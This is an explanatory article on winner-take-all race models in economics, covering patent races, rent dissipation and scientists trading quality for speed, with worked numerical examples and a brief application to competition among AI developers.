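# Winner-take-all races and the sacrifice of quality for speed, from patent races to AI agents

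## What a race rewards: speed, spending, quality and patience

In the economics of innovation, a race is a competition in which the reward depends on finishing before rivals. Two companies working on the same invention are in a race if only the first to finish can patent it. A baking contest in which the judges taste every cake at four o'clock is not a race, because a baker gains nothing by finishing early. Economists have modelled races since the late 1970s, first among firms seeking patents and later among scientists seeking credit for a discovery. Since 2013, researchers have applied similar models to developers of artificial intelligence (AI), who may be able to move faster by giving up safety. The common worry is that competitors in a race will spend too much, finish too soon, or release something less carefully made than they would have without rivals.

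### What the winner gets, and who wins

Races differ in how much a competitor loses by coming second. In a winner-take-all race, the first to finish gets the whole prize, as when a radio station gives concert tickets to the first caller with the right answer. Theorists typically assume that patent races work this way. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) doubts that this assumption fits real patents, since rivals can often imitate a patented invention, and uses a model in which the loser earns something too.

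The consolation share is the fraction of the winner's reward that a later finisher still receives. An athletics meeting that pays 1,000 dollars for first place and 400 for second has a consolation share of 40 percent. In science the share may be much higher. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2023) found that races for priority among structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, are not winner-take-all. Papers from second-place teams receive 21 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. If citations are the reward, the consolation share is about 79 percent, but this figure is rough because citations are only part of what a scientist stands to gain.

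Decisiveness is how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Dice make a single game of backgammon less decisive than a game of chess: the slightly better player wins both more often than not, but chess leaves less room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, write it as a number, m. If two states perform at levels k₁ and k₂, the chance that the first state wins is

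e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness, m, is 1, and 88 percent of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 percent. In the model, a state raises its performance by investing less in safety, so decisiveness also affects how much it can gain by doing so.

Preemption means that a rival finishes first and takes the prize. A house buyer who waits for a full survey of the roof risks being preempted, since another buyer may sign without one. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues also use the word in a stronger sense in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, where a firm that is behind drops out long before the finish because it has no hope of pulling ahead.

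In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each competitor, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. For example, when everyone at a concert is standing, anyone who sits down alone sees only backs. Everyone therefore keeps standing, although they would all see just as well if they all sat. An equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for everyone in it.

An externality is an effect of one person's choice on others that the chooser neither pays for nor gets paid for, like smoke from a garden bonfire drifting over a neighbour's washing. In a race, the prize determines whether one firm's spending harms or helps its rival. Doraszelski points out that when the winner takes all, every extra dollar one firm spends on research brings its rival closer to losing. Neither firm counts that harm, so both invest more than they would if they decided together. If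 the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, the same dollar brings both firms closer to the finish, and each invests too little.

### Hazard rates and discount rates

Nobody knows in advance on which day a research project will succeed. The models therefore describe finishing times with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Someone who waits at a stop where buses come at random faces a hazard rate of a bus. If the rate h stays constant, the chance that nothing has happened by time t is e^(−h·t). At a hazard rate of 0.5 a year, that leaves a 61 percent chance that nothing has happened after one year and 37 percent after two. (One might expect 50 percent after the first year. But the rate applies at each moment only to the cases still open, and after six months those are already down to 78 percent.)

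Hazard rates of independent events add together. If two laboratories each have a rate of 0.5 a year, their joint rate is 1 a year, and the chance that neither has finished after a year is 37 percent.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same measure to accidents, specifically the danger that an AI system causes a catastrophe. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a probability of about 11 percent. The total is slightly less than 12 percent because the catastrophe can happen only once.

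A discount rate measures how much less a person values a reward for each year they have to wait for it. Someone who values 95 dollars today as much as 100 dollars in a year has a discount rate of about 5 percent a year. At that rate, 100 dollars in ten years is worth about 60 dollars to them now. Patience here means a low discount rate, so later rewards count almost as much as early ones.

### Four things that people call rushing

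A competitor who "rushes" may be spending more, finishing earlier, releasing less mature work, or taking risks that others also bear. These often occur together, but each can occur without some of the others, so evidence of one is not necessarily evidence of another.

In Bitcoin mining, competitors spend more without finishing earlier. Miners run computers that guess at the solution to a puzzle, and whoever solves it collects new bitcoins. A miner who buys more machines wins more often, but as *Bitcoin* (2018) explains, the software adjusts the difficulty so that miners solve one puzzle every ten minutes on average, however much computing power they use. Ma, Gans and Tourky show in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* that mining is formally an extension of the standard models of research races. For a given reward, free entry alone determines how many resources the miners use, and the difficulty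 of the puzzles affects only how long transactions take.

The COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of finishing earlier by spending more, with no evident loss of quality. Developing a vaccine normally takes about ten years or longer. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that the federal programme Operation Warp Speed could shorten this to about ten months. Companies saved time by overlapping or combining phases of clinical trials and by starting large-scale manufacturing before the trials had ended. *Operation Warp Speed* (GAO, 2021) reports that development otherwise generally followed traditional practices, and *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines* (Golob, Lugogo and colleagues, 2021) also reports that developers followed the same steps as for other vaccines. The two vaccines that the US regulator authorised in December 2020 showed about 95 percent efficacy. The US government had committed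 more than 18 billion dollars to development and to doses it bought before anyone knew whether they would work.

The gamble was therefore mostly financial. *Development of the Commercial Manufacturing Process for Nirmatrelvir in 17 Months* describes a similar gamble on a COVID-19 drug, whose chemists say they worked "at risk", meaning financial and business risk, not danger to patients or workers. Speed still left some things unknown. When the regulator authorised the vaccines, the companies had monitored volunteers for about two months after vaccination, and the first large trials had left out children and pregnant women.

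In structural biology, competition has cut into maturation, the time spent improving a result after its author could already have released it. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compared protein structures of high and low scientific potential, judged by what researchers could have known beforehand. Scientists finished the high-potential structures, which attract more rivals, over two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. Darwin had made a similar complaint about the custom of attaching the first describer's name to a species, which he thought put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

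A poor protein structure mainly inconveniences later researchers, who have to redo it. Other failures could harm far more people. Before the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945, the physicist Edward Teller feared that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that he privately urged the US government to delay so that physicists could do more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that the danger was improbable, yet some worry remained until after the test. Even a bomb that was well made and worked exactly as intended would have posed this danger, and it would have done so to people in every country, including the rival that the Americans were trying to beat.

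A shared disaster is a failure that one competitor causes and that destroys value for all of them. It involves a distinct externality, which Gan calls the hazard externality, because each AI company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds. A company can take this risk even with a polished product and an ordinary budget.

### Patience and haste

Haste means finishing or releasing something sooner, with less quality or safety, than one would without rivals. This behaviour does not show how patient someone is, because patience is a preference. An impatient inventor who has no competitors and sells a crude machine early is not hasty in this sense, because rivals did not influence the choice. Even a very patient inventor may be hasty if someone else is about to file for the same patent.

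In the marshmallow task, an adult offers a child one marshmallow now, or two if the child can wait until the adult returns. Psychologists long treated the waiting time as a measure of self-control, but *Rational snacking* (Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin, 2013) shows that an unreliable adult can shorten it. Before the task, each child dealt with an adult who either kept promises or broke them. Children who had met the unreliable adult waited about three minutes on average and the others about twelve, according to the University of Rochester's *Delaying Gratification Depends as Much on Nurture as on Nature*. Only one of the 14 children in the unreliable group lasted the full 15 minutes, against nine in the other group. The difference is large, though the groups were small. A broken promise works like a hazard rate on the second marshmallow, since it is sensible for a child to eat the first if the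 second may never come.

The closest evidence on competition itself is a survey experiment that Hill and Stein ran with researchers from several fields. They randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who believed that a project was very competitive reported working faster and doing fewer quality checks. Because the versions were assigned at random, a difference in patience between the groups is unlikely to explain the result. However, scientists' survey answers may differ from what they do in practice.

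In Fudenberg and colleagues' calculation of what a place in a patent race is worth, the discount rate and the firms' hazard rates add together in the same exponent, so delay reduces a competitor's expected reward through both. If a scientist who discounts at only 2 percent a year has a result ready to publish, she could spend another year improving it, but a rival might publish first, at a hazard rate of 0.5 a year. Adding the two gives her an effective discount rate of 0.52 a year.

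| The scientist's situation | How much a year's work must add to the result's value to justify waiting |
|---|---|
| Discounts at 2 percent, no rival | 2 percent |
| Discounts at 20 percent, no rival | 22 percent |
| Discounts at 2 percent, one rival, winner takes all | 68 percent |
| Discounts at 2 percent, one rival, consolation share of 79 percent | 11 percent |

The numbers are only an illustration and are based on a fixed pace for the rival, whereas real rivals respond to each other. Still, the patient scientist with a rival has far more reason to publish immediately than the impatient one who works alone. Most of that pressure disappears when the reward for coming second is nearly as large as the reward for coming first.

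Patience can make a race fiercer. A prize that brings in 1 million dollars a year forever is worth 20 million today to somebody who discounts at 5 percent and 50 million to somebody who discounts at 2 percent, so the more patient competitor has more reason to fight for it. But she also has more to lose from a shared disaster that would wipe out those later years. It is therefore hard to tell in advance whether patience will make her compete harder or more carefully.

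Does a prize for being first make even patient competitors rush, and would those who rush beat those who take their time? Even if the answer to the first question is yes, the second remains open. A company that releases early may win the prize and keep it, but it may also lose its customers to a better product a year later, or cause an accident that ends the race for everyone.

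## Patent races: how a prize for the first sets spending and speed

In the 1970s economists were debating whether firms innovate more when they have many rivals or few. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled innovation as a race. Several identical firms pursue the same invention, each chooses its research spending, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. Loury concluded that, for any number of firms, each spends more than would be best for all of them together. Over the next three years Lee and Wilde, Dasgupta and Stiglitz, and Reinganum published variations on the model.

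### Races without memory

In these models, a firm's spending sets its success rate, or hazard rate of making the invention, but not its finishing date. A firm with a success rate of 2 a year needs six months on average, but it may succeed tomorrow or in three years. Economists call such a race memoryless because past research doesn't improve a firm's chance of succeeding next. In the same way, a second fishing rod raises the chance of a bite in the next minute, but an hour without a bite brings the next one no closer.

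Suppose a firm has a success rate of a and its rival has a rate of b. The firm wins a/(a + b) of the time, so a firm with a rate of 3 beats a firm with a rate of 1 in three races out of four. As long as the race is still on, the firm expects to earn a·V a year, where V is the prize, and pays a running cost of c a year. The two success rates and the discount rate r add together, so a dollar that the firm gets only if the race is still on after t years is worth e^(−(r+a+b)·t) dollars today. Adding up all future moments gives

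value to the firm = (a·V − c) / (r + a + b).

Apart from a fixed entry fee, this is the formula of Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*.

Suppose two firms are racing for a prize of 10 million dollars, and the discount rate is 0.1. A success rate of a costs a² million dollars a year, so doubling the rate quadruples the annual cost. If the firms decided together, each would choose a rate of about 0.66, and each firm's half of the project would be worth 4.34 million dollars.

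One firm can gain by breaking this plan. If its rival stays at 0.66, its best rate is about 2.10, which raises its own value to 5.80 million and cuts its rival's to 2.15 million. The rival then does better at 2.98 than at 0.66, which gives the first firm a reason to go faster. They stop at about 3.37 each, where neither can gain by changing only its own rate.

| | Two rivals | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
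| Success rate of each firm | 3.37 a year | 0.66 a year |
| Average wait for the invention | 54 days | 277 days |
| Combined spending while the search lasts | 22.7 million a year | 0.87 million a year |
| Average total spending | 3.37 million | 0.66 million |
| Joint value | 6.5 million | 8.7 million |

The rivals get the invention about seven months earlier. In present value, getting the prize sooner is worth an extra $0.56 million to them, and they spend an extra $2.70 million to do it.

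The reason is that a rival makes winning more urgent. A firm keeps raising its rate until a little more speed costs as much as it brings in. At a rate of a, extra speed costs 2a, and what it brings is a better chance of exchanging a place in the race for the prize. If v is the value of that place, the firm therefore stops where

2a = V − v.

A place in the race is worth 3.27 million, so winning today would make a firm 6.73 million richer. Firms that plan together already own a project worth 8.68 million, so success today would add only 1.32 million. They will eventually get the prize anyway, and speed only shortens the wait. For a racing firm, speed also prevents the other firm from winning, but that part of the benefit is the rival's loss.

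### One payment or a running bill

In Loury's model, firms pay for their research in a single sum at the start, and one of his main results is that each firm invests less as the number of rivals grows. Lee and Wilde instead assume a running cost that stops when any firm succeeds. With that change, each firm invests more as the number of rivals grows.

The right-hand columns use the same example, except that each firm pays a² million dollars once instead of every year. The rates on the two sides are therefore not comparable, and the relevant difference is in how they change as firms join.

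| Number of firms | Running cost: rate of each firm | Running cost: average wait | Single payment: rate of each firm | Single payment: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.37 | 1.8 months | 1.12 | 5.4 months |
| 3 | 4.01 | 1.0 month | 1.05 | 3.8 months |
| 4 | 4.29 | 0.7 months | 0.96 | 3.1 months |

When a firm has to pay for all its research in advance, fast rivals make the research less likely to succeed but don't reduce its cost. When the firm pays as it goes, fast rivals also shorten the time for which it has to pay. Research equipment is closer to the first case, which is Loury's, and researchers' salaries are closer to the second, which is Lee and Wilde's. Most real projects need both, so the models do not show whether a firm works harder when it has more rivals. In both models, however, the invention arrives sooner with more firms in the race, and each firm invests more than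 it would under a joint plan.

In Reinganum's version, all competition ends on a fixed date, and firms change their effort as that date approaches. Doraszelski (2008) shows that if the race has no end date and firms discount the prize as well as their costs, each firm chooses one level of effort and keeps to it until somebody wins.

Loury also found that too many firms enter. In the example with running costs, a third firm can expect to make about 1.98 million dollars, so it will join if joining costs less than that. But its entry reduces what the two existing firms can expect to make by about 2.58 million dollars in total. The newcomer has no reason to care about their loss, so firms keep entering as long as they expect a profit.

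The same thing can happen when the number of researchers is fixed and they only choose what to work on. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) finds that too many of them crowd into "hot" problems, those with the highest expected return. Suppose one problem is worth 150 and another is worth 100. A researcher working alone on either has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and two working separately on the same problem have a 75 percent chance between them. If each takes a different problem, the expected total is 125. If both work on the more valuable one, the expected total is only 112.5, but neither has a reason to switch, because each expects 56.25 by staying and 50 by switching.

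Hopenhayn and Squintani also find that competitors solve good problems too soon. A good unsolved problem will still be valuable next year, and a planner would consider this when deciding where to send people first. Competing researchers do not, because they expect others to have crowded into any good problem by then. A patent cannot correct this because it covers the solution, not the problem.

### When a lead ends the race

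In a memoryless race, a firm that has searched for five years is in the same position as one that started this morning. Fudenberg and colleagues object that such a contest is not really a race, because nobody can be ahead. In their own models, progress accumulates, and the result can be the opposite of frantic competition.

In the simplest of these models, two firms spend money at the same fixed pace, and their success rates rise with experience. The project would be profitable for one firm, but if both stayed until the end, both would lose money. One firm starts slightly earlier. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the other firm then never competes, even if it is only a day behind and would have had almost as good a chance of making the discovery first.

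The proof works backwards from later in the race. Research loses money at first and becomes profitable once a firm has enough experience. The early firm reaches the point at which it would stay even against a rival one day before the late firm does. From then on, the late firm knows that the early firm will not leave, so continuing would cost it more than it could expect to win. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so the late firm drops out immediately rather than pay for months of research that it would have to abandon. Threatening to stay whatever happens would not drive the leader out, because the leader knows that carrying out the threat would be irrational.

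Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It depends on the follower having no way to leapfrog the leader, that is, to get ahead in accumulated progress. It can happen even if the follower could still win by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways a follower can leapfrog.

One is research in stages, where a firm first has to make a preliminary discovery and then turn it into something it can patent. Suppose the prize is again 10 million dollars and the discount rate 0.1. Each stage has a success rate of 1 a year, and research costs 2.5 million a year in the first stage and 6 million in the second. A firm in the second stage expects to make 3.64 million if it is alone there and 1.90 million if a rival is there too.

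Once one firm makes the preliminary discovery, the other gives up, because it would have to pay 2.5 million a year, at a success rate of 1 a year, to reach a stage worth only 1.90 million. While both firms are still in the first stage, each has an even chance of making the discovery first, and the race is worth 0.54 million to each. They therefore compete until one of them makes the discovery, long before there is a patent. If experience also counts in the first stage, the firm that is behind may drop out at once, stay for a limited time, or stay throughout, depending on the costs and rates.

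A race can also continue when firms learn how hard their rivals are working only after a delay, because the follower can catch up before the leader responds. As this delay shrinks towards zero, the model returns to ε-preemption. So a leader may face no competition if it can watch its rivals closely, but otherwise it has to keep up its effort.

Harris and Vickers developed multistage races further. In their 1985 work, firms advance predictably but may differ in how much they value the prize, how strongly they discount the future, how efficiently they make progress, and how far they are from the finish. A firm closer to the finish is therefore not necessarily the favourite. Their 1987 version adds luck to each stage, and the firm that is behind does not quit immediately but spends less than the leader and tends to fall further back.

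### Why a laggard might work harder

Competitors sometimes respond to a rival's challenge by stepping up their own efforts, as in the cases Doraszelski (2003) describes in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*. When Celera Genomics announced in 1998 that it would try to sequence the human genome first, the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sped up its work. After the small chip maker Transmeta introduced a processor that used very little power, Intel promised a version of its own chip to match it. If small leads decided races, one would instead expect a short fight at the start, after which the winner would finish the work undisturbed.

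In Doraszelski's model a firm's success rate has two parts:

success rate = λ·u + γ·z^ψ.

Here u is the firm's current effort and z is the knowledge it has built up from earlier effort, some of which it may forget. The numbers λ and γ set how much current effort and accumulated knowledge contribute, respectively, and ψ determines whether each addition to knowledge is more or less useful than the last. If γ is zero, past effort does not matter and the race is memoryless again.

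A firm with a lot of knowledge has a good chance of success even if it does little today, so it tends to ease off. The firm that is behind has less knowledge to rely on and eventually works harder than the leader. Early in the race, though, it may work less hard than the leader if each bit of knowledge adds more to the chance of success than the last. Competition is also not always fiercest when the two firms are level, whereas in the multistage models it is.

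Doraszelski could not solve these equations exactly, so he approximated the solutions by computer. His results are therefore less general than a proof, although he checked them for a range of values. The older evidence does not clearly favour one kind of model either. Doraszelski cites Lerner's 1997 study of disk-drive makers as evidence that laggards try to catch up, while Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, cite it as support for Reinganum.

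A lead can thus end a race, weaken it, or make the laggard try harder. Which of these happens depends on whether the laggard can still become the favourite and on how much the leader can rely on past work. A prize for the first therefore does not always produce a long and wasteful contest, because if one firm gives up at the start, the other can work at the pace it would have chosen alone.

### What happens if the loser gets something

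Firms in a race use up part of the prize in fighting over it, a loss economists call rent dissipation. In the worked example, they lose about $2.1 million of a possible $8.7 million. Doraszelski's main objection in his 2008 paper is that the result that firms lose this money by overspending depends on assuming the winner takes all.

Firms invest too much if losing the race is worth less to them than staying in it. They invest too little if losing is worth more, because each would then rather wait and copy the other.

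In his first numerical case, a patent gives the winner everything. The firms invest about twice as much as they would under a joint plan, the race takes three years on average instead of almost six, and the joint value falls by 12 percent. In his second case, the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free. The firms then invest little more than half as much as they should, the wait is almost seven years instead of about four, and the joint value falls by 5 percent.

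The earlier example with running costs shows where racing turns into waiting once the loser is also paid. The winner still gets 10 million dollars, the loser now gets a consolation payment set as a share of that amount, and the joint plan counts both payments.

| Consolation share | Each firm's rate in the race | Each firm's rate under a joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 3.37 | 0.66 |
| 50 percent | 1.79 | 0.82 |
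| 82 percent | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 percent | 0.54 | 0.95 |

Giving second place half the prize removes most of the excess, but the firms still go more than twice as fast as they would if they coordinated. In this example, they overinvest until second place's share reaches about 82 percent. So even if real patents are leaky and losers get something, firms may still race too hard, depending on how much the losers get.

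A smaller prize also slows the race. In one of Doraszelski's examples, an invention is worth 0.23, in arbitrary units, and the loser gets nothing. A prize of about 0.11, just under half that value, is enough to produce the best level of effort.

So far "too much" has meant more than the firms would choose if they shared the profits, but customers and other inventors also benefit from an invention. Doraszelski cites a study of 17 industrial innovations by Mansfield and colleagues, who estimated a median yearly return of 56 percent to society and 25 percent to the firms. If society gains more than the firms do, some of the extra speed is worthwhile.

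In the worked example, though, doubling the invention's value to society from 10 million to 20 million dollars would raise each firm's best rate for society only from 0.66 to 0.95, far below the 3.37 that they choose. The invention would have to be worth about 233 million dollars to justify that speed. The gap could close with a smaller prize or a more urgent invention, so the example does not show that real firms do too much research. Economists who study research spending mostly worry that firms do too little, and racing may partly make up for that.

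### What patent records show

Real patent races are hard to find, because a patent does not show whether another firm was pursuing the same invention. Thompson and Kuhn looked for them by using software to search more than four million US patent office documents for a particular kind of rejection. The office normally keeps a new application secret for 18 months, so two firms can apply for the same invention without knowing about each other. The examiner later rejects the overlapping claims in the second application because they are no longer new, and names the earlier application as the reason.

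In April 2005, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way of detecting events in the heart. Pacesetter filed an overlapping application eight months later. Both companies received patents, but the examiner rejected some of Pacesetter's claims because Cardiac Pacemakers had made them earlier.

Thompson and Kuhn conclude that 10 to 11 percent of patents were in races. The share was about 16 percent in computing and 13 percent in communications, but only 5 percent in biotechnology. They offer several possible reasons for the low share in biotechnology, including that patents there are easier to enforce. A firm that expects to lose may not enter a race if the winner's patent would stop it from continuing its work.

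Few of these races were winner-take-all. Of the losers, 67 percent still received a patent, though a narrower one, because parts of their application did not overlap with the winner's. The other 33 percent abandoned their applications, compared with about 12 percent of winners. Thompson and Kuhn summarized this difference between theory and practice on a 2019 slide as "Winner Takes More". A narrow patent may be nearly worthless or may cover the part that sells, and they did not measure how much money either side made, so these figures do not show the losers' share of the prize.

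To measure the effect of winning, Thompson and Kuhn studied pairs of patent applications filed within six months of each other. They argue that in races this close, small accidents such as a lawyer's illness can decide who files first. The winners and losers were similar in size and research spending, and the 100 firms with the most patents won about as often as coin flips would predict.

Firms that won a patent race were 11 percent more likely to do further research on the invention and did 14 percent more of it. Thompson and Kuhn measured further research by how often a firm's later patents cited its own earlier patent. Firms may differ in how readily they cite themselves, but this problem is smaller than with citations by other firms, since both the winner and the loser know their own patents. Winners' later patents also stayed closer to the original one, whereas losers seem to have looked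 for ways around the winner's claims.

Thompson and Kuhn found that winning or losing a race had no effect on a firm's overall research spending or profits. A large company runs many races at once and wins about half of the close ones, so a single result changes little. Most of the models assume that a firm has only one project, and for such firms a loss matters much more. Hong (2024), in *Beyond the finish line*, argues that losing leads a firm to innovate more than winning does, because managers worry about their own position. Hong expects the effect to be stronger when shareholders have short horizons. This does not necessarily contradict Thompson and Kuhn's result for projects, since a firm could abandon the losing project and put more effort into others.

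Thompson and Kuhn could not count firms that gave up early when they saw that a rival was ahead, because those firms never filed an application. Their data do show that many firms keep going until late in development, which is evidence against ε-preemption as a general rule. But those firms may not have known that they were behind. Some may not have known that they had a rival, in which case they cannot have sped up because of one.

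### Faster, but the same invention

In all these models, an invention is equally good whether it arrives after 54 days or 277. Firms that hurry spend more money, but they don't skip tests or file half-finished designs. The models can therefore explain why a prize for the first leads to more spending and an earlier finish, but they don't let firms trade quality for speed.

Patent records hint that races may also lower the quality of the work. In IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), Thompson writes that firms in fields with many races filed 53 percent more patents than others and seemed to patent in smaller steps rather than wait for bigger milestones. Both observations have other explanations. A firm that files more patents will end up in more races even if it never hurries, and examiners may narrow patents in a crowded field because more of it has already been claimed.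 Work patented in small steps can also be careful. Finding out whether competitors release worse work requires a model in which a firm already has something it could release and must decide whether to keep improving it.

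## Releasing work too early: theory and evidence from science

A researcher with a promising idea can publish it now or keep improving it and risk somebody else publishing first. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models this choice, which is missing from the patent models above. One of its examples is Charles Darwin, who in 1856 came across a paper on new species by another naturalist, Alfred Russel Wallace, and couldn't decide whether to write a complete account of natural selection or a short summary. Two years later Wallace sent him a manuscript that closely resembled Darwin's theory. Darwin settled for a sketch of about a dozen pages, and members of the Linnean Society heard both men's papers on the same day.

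### When to stop improving

Suppose a scientist works on a result for m years before she publishes it. Its quality is Q(m), which rises with m, but more and more slowly. She discounts later rewards at a rate r, a rival publishes at a hazard rate λ, and the winner takes all. The chance that the rival has not published by year m is e^(−λ·m), so her expected reward in today's terms is

Q(m) · e^(−(r+λ)·m).

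Another day of work is worthwhile if it raises the quality by a larger percentage than the expected reward loses through waiting. She should stop when the two are equal:

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + λ.

The left side is the percentage rate at which the result is improving. The right side again adds the hazard rate to the discount rate, so the threat of preemption acts like extra impatience. If r is 0.05 and λ is 0.5, the sum is 0.55 a year, or about 1 percent a week. The scientist publishes once another week would improve the result by less than 1 percent. If she had no rival, she would continue until a week's work added less than 0.1 percent.

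For example, if Q(m) = 1 − e^(−m), so that quality starts at 0 and approaches 1, the best time to stop is m = ln(1 + 1/(r + λ)).

If the loser keeps a share s of the reward, the rival can take away only the difference between first and second place. The condition becomes

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + λ · (1−s)·e^(−λ·m) / (s + (1−s)·e^(−λ·m)),

assuming that the scientist publishes on the date she planned even if the rival gets there first.

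| The scientist's situation | Years of work | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| No rival, discounts at 5 percent | 3.04 | 0.95 |
| No rival, discounts at 2 percent | 3.93 | 0.98 |
| Rival, winner takes all, discounts at 5 percent | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Rival, winner takes all, discounts at 2 percent | 1.07 | 0.66 |
| Rival, loser keeps 79 percent, discounts at 5 percent | 2.55 | 0.92 |

A scientist who discounts the future at 2 percent instead of 5 would work almost eleven months longer alone, but only 13 days longer in a winner-take-all race. If the loser keeps 79 percent, she still publishes about six months earlier than she would alone, but gives up little quality because the last months of work add the least.

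### When the rival is working in secret

The rival's hazard rate was fixed in that calculation, but it depends on how long the rival lets ideas mature, and the rival is making the same decision. Bobtcheff and colleagues therefore work out both researchers' decisions together. In their model, each researcher has a breakthrough at a random time, keeps it secret, and chooses how long to develop it. Neither knows whether the other has an idea until one of them publishes, and the loser gets nothing.

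In the simplest case, breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate λ. Each researcher then waits the same length of time before publishing, whenever the breakthrough comes. Publications arrive at the same rate as breakthroughs, only later, so the condition for when to stop is the same as before.

If breakthroughs become more frequent over time, researchers develop later ideas for less time than earlier ones. Publications then follow each other more closely than the breakthroughs behind them, which raises the hazard rate further. Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions their model has only one equilibrium, so researchers in it can't escape the rush merely by expecting each other to be patient. If there were two equilibria, they would drift apart over time until researchers in the slower one were waiting longer than they would with no rival, which nobody would choose to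 do.

Secrecy protects quality here. If both researchers knew they had made the same breakthrough at the same moment, each would want to publish just before the other, so both would publish immediately. When neither knows, waiting is worth some risk because the other may have nothing. In Fudenberg and colleagues' patent race, by contrast, a firm that can see it is behind drops out, and the leader can slow down.

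Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that researchers who get better at discovering ideas may produce worse work, while researchers who get better at developing them tend to produce better work. The worked example shows why. Let Q(m) = 1 − e^(−k·m), where k is the speed at which a researcher improves an idea. If the winner takes all, quality at publication is

k / (k + r + λ).

| Change, starting from k = 1 and λ = 0.5 | Years of work | Quality |
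|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Both researchers discover ideas twice as fast (λ = 1) | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Both develop ideas twice as fast (k = 2) | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Both changes together | 0.53 | 0.66 |

Faster discovery makes each researcher's rival more likely to publish soon, while faster development makes each day of work more productive without raising that risk. Faster developers publish sooner and still do better work, so time spent is an unreliable guide to quality.

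Researchers in a field where ideas come more easily may therefore produce more papers or patents, but of lower quality. Bobtcheff and colleagues warn that a rising number of patents may only mean that the race has become fiercer, not that research is productive.

When two competing researchers differ in ability, the more able one lets ideas mature longer. That researcher has ideas more often, and so faces less risk that the other will publish first. As a result, the researcher who makes discoveries faster also publishes more careful work.

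### Why important problems attract hasty work

Ideas simply arrive in that model. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein add an earlier decision about how much to invest in starting a project. Two scientists can each spend time and money trying to start the same project, for instance by growing a protein crystal, and spending more makes success more likely. A scientist who succeeds then decides how long to work on the project, without knowing whether the other has started.

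Let g be the chance that the rival has started, and suppose that the two starting dates can differ by up to Δ years in either direction. With the winner's credit set to 1 and the loser's to s, the condition that Hill and Stein derive is

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + g·(1−s) / (Δ·(2 − g·(1−s))).

The last term is 0.5 if Δ is two years, the winner takes all, and the rival has certainly started. The scientist in the example then stops after 1.04 years, as before. If the chance that the rival has started is only 50 percent, the term falls to 0.17, and she works for 1.73 years and reaches a quality of 0.82.

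The project's importance does not appear in this condition. If a project is worth ten times as much, a scientist loses ten times as much by being preempted, but she also gains ten times as much from each extra day of work, so she would work equally long on both projects if the chance of a rival were the same. But important projects attract more investment, which makes a rival more likely. Hill and Stein conclude that scientists will do their least careful work on the problems they consider most important.

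A planner who cared only about the knowledge would not mind who published it, and so would wait until Q′/Q = r, as a scientist working alone would. This assumes that society is in no more of a hurry than the scientist and that nobody will improve the result later.

### Grading protein structures

To test these predictions, Hill and Stein needed to measure the quality of scientists' work separately from how interesting the subject was. Citations reflect both, but structural biology has a better measure, because almost everyone in the field submits their results to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that grades them.

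Most of these structures come from X-ray crystallography. A scientist first grows a crystal of the protein, which takes a lot of trial and error, and then sends X-rays through it and records the pattern they make. She then builds a model of the protein's atoms and adjusts it until it fits the pattern well enough. She can cut corners by accepting a mediocre crystal or ending the adjustments early. Hill and Stein combine three grades of a structure's quality into one index.

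| Measure | What it captures | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) | The finest detail in the X-ray data | Below 1.5, single atoms are visible; above 4, their positions mean nothing |
| R-free | How badly the model fits data that the scientist set aside for checking | 0 is a perfect fit; a random arrangement of atoms scores about 0.63 |
| Ramachandran outliers | How often the protein's backbone bends at implausible angles | Usually a sign of mistakes in the model |

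The archive calculates or checks these grades itself, so scientists can't inflate the grades of their own work. In 2014 it graded all its older structures in the same way.

Hill and Stein measured maturation as the time from the X-ray experiment to when the structure was submitted. This leaves out crystal growth, which can be the longest step, so their results on speed are less certain than those on quality.

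To estimate potential, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using a statistical model based only on facts known beforehand, such as the protein's type, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. The predictions account for only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rankings, so they are poor at identifying individual successes, but they do separate promising groups of proteins from less promising ones.

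### Is competition the cause?

The main comparison is between structures at the 90th and the 10th percentile of potential. In ordinary university and company laboratories, about 6 percent of the low-potential structures were in a race where both teams had submitted before either result became public. The share was 3.8 percentage points higher for high-potential structures, which were also completed over two months faster and were about 0.7 standard deviations worse in quality. A drop of that size would move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

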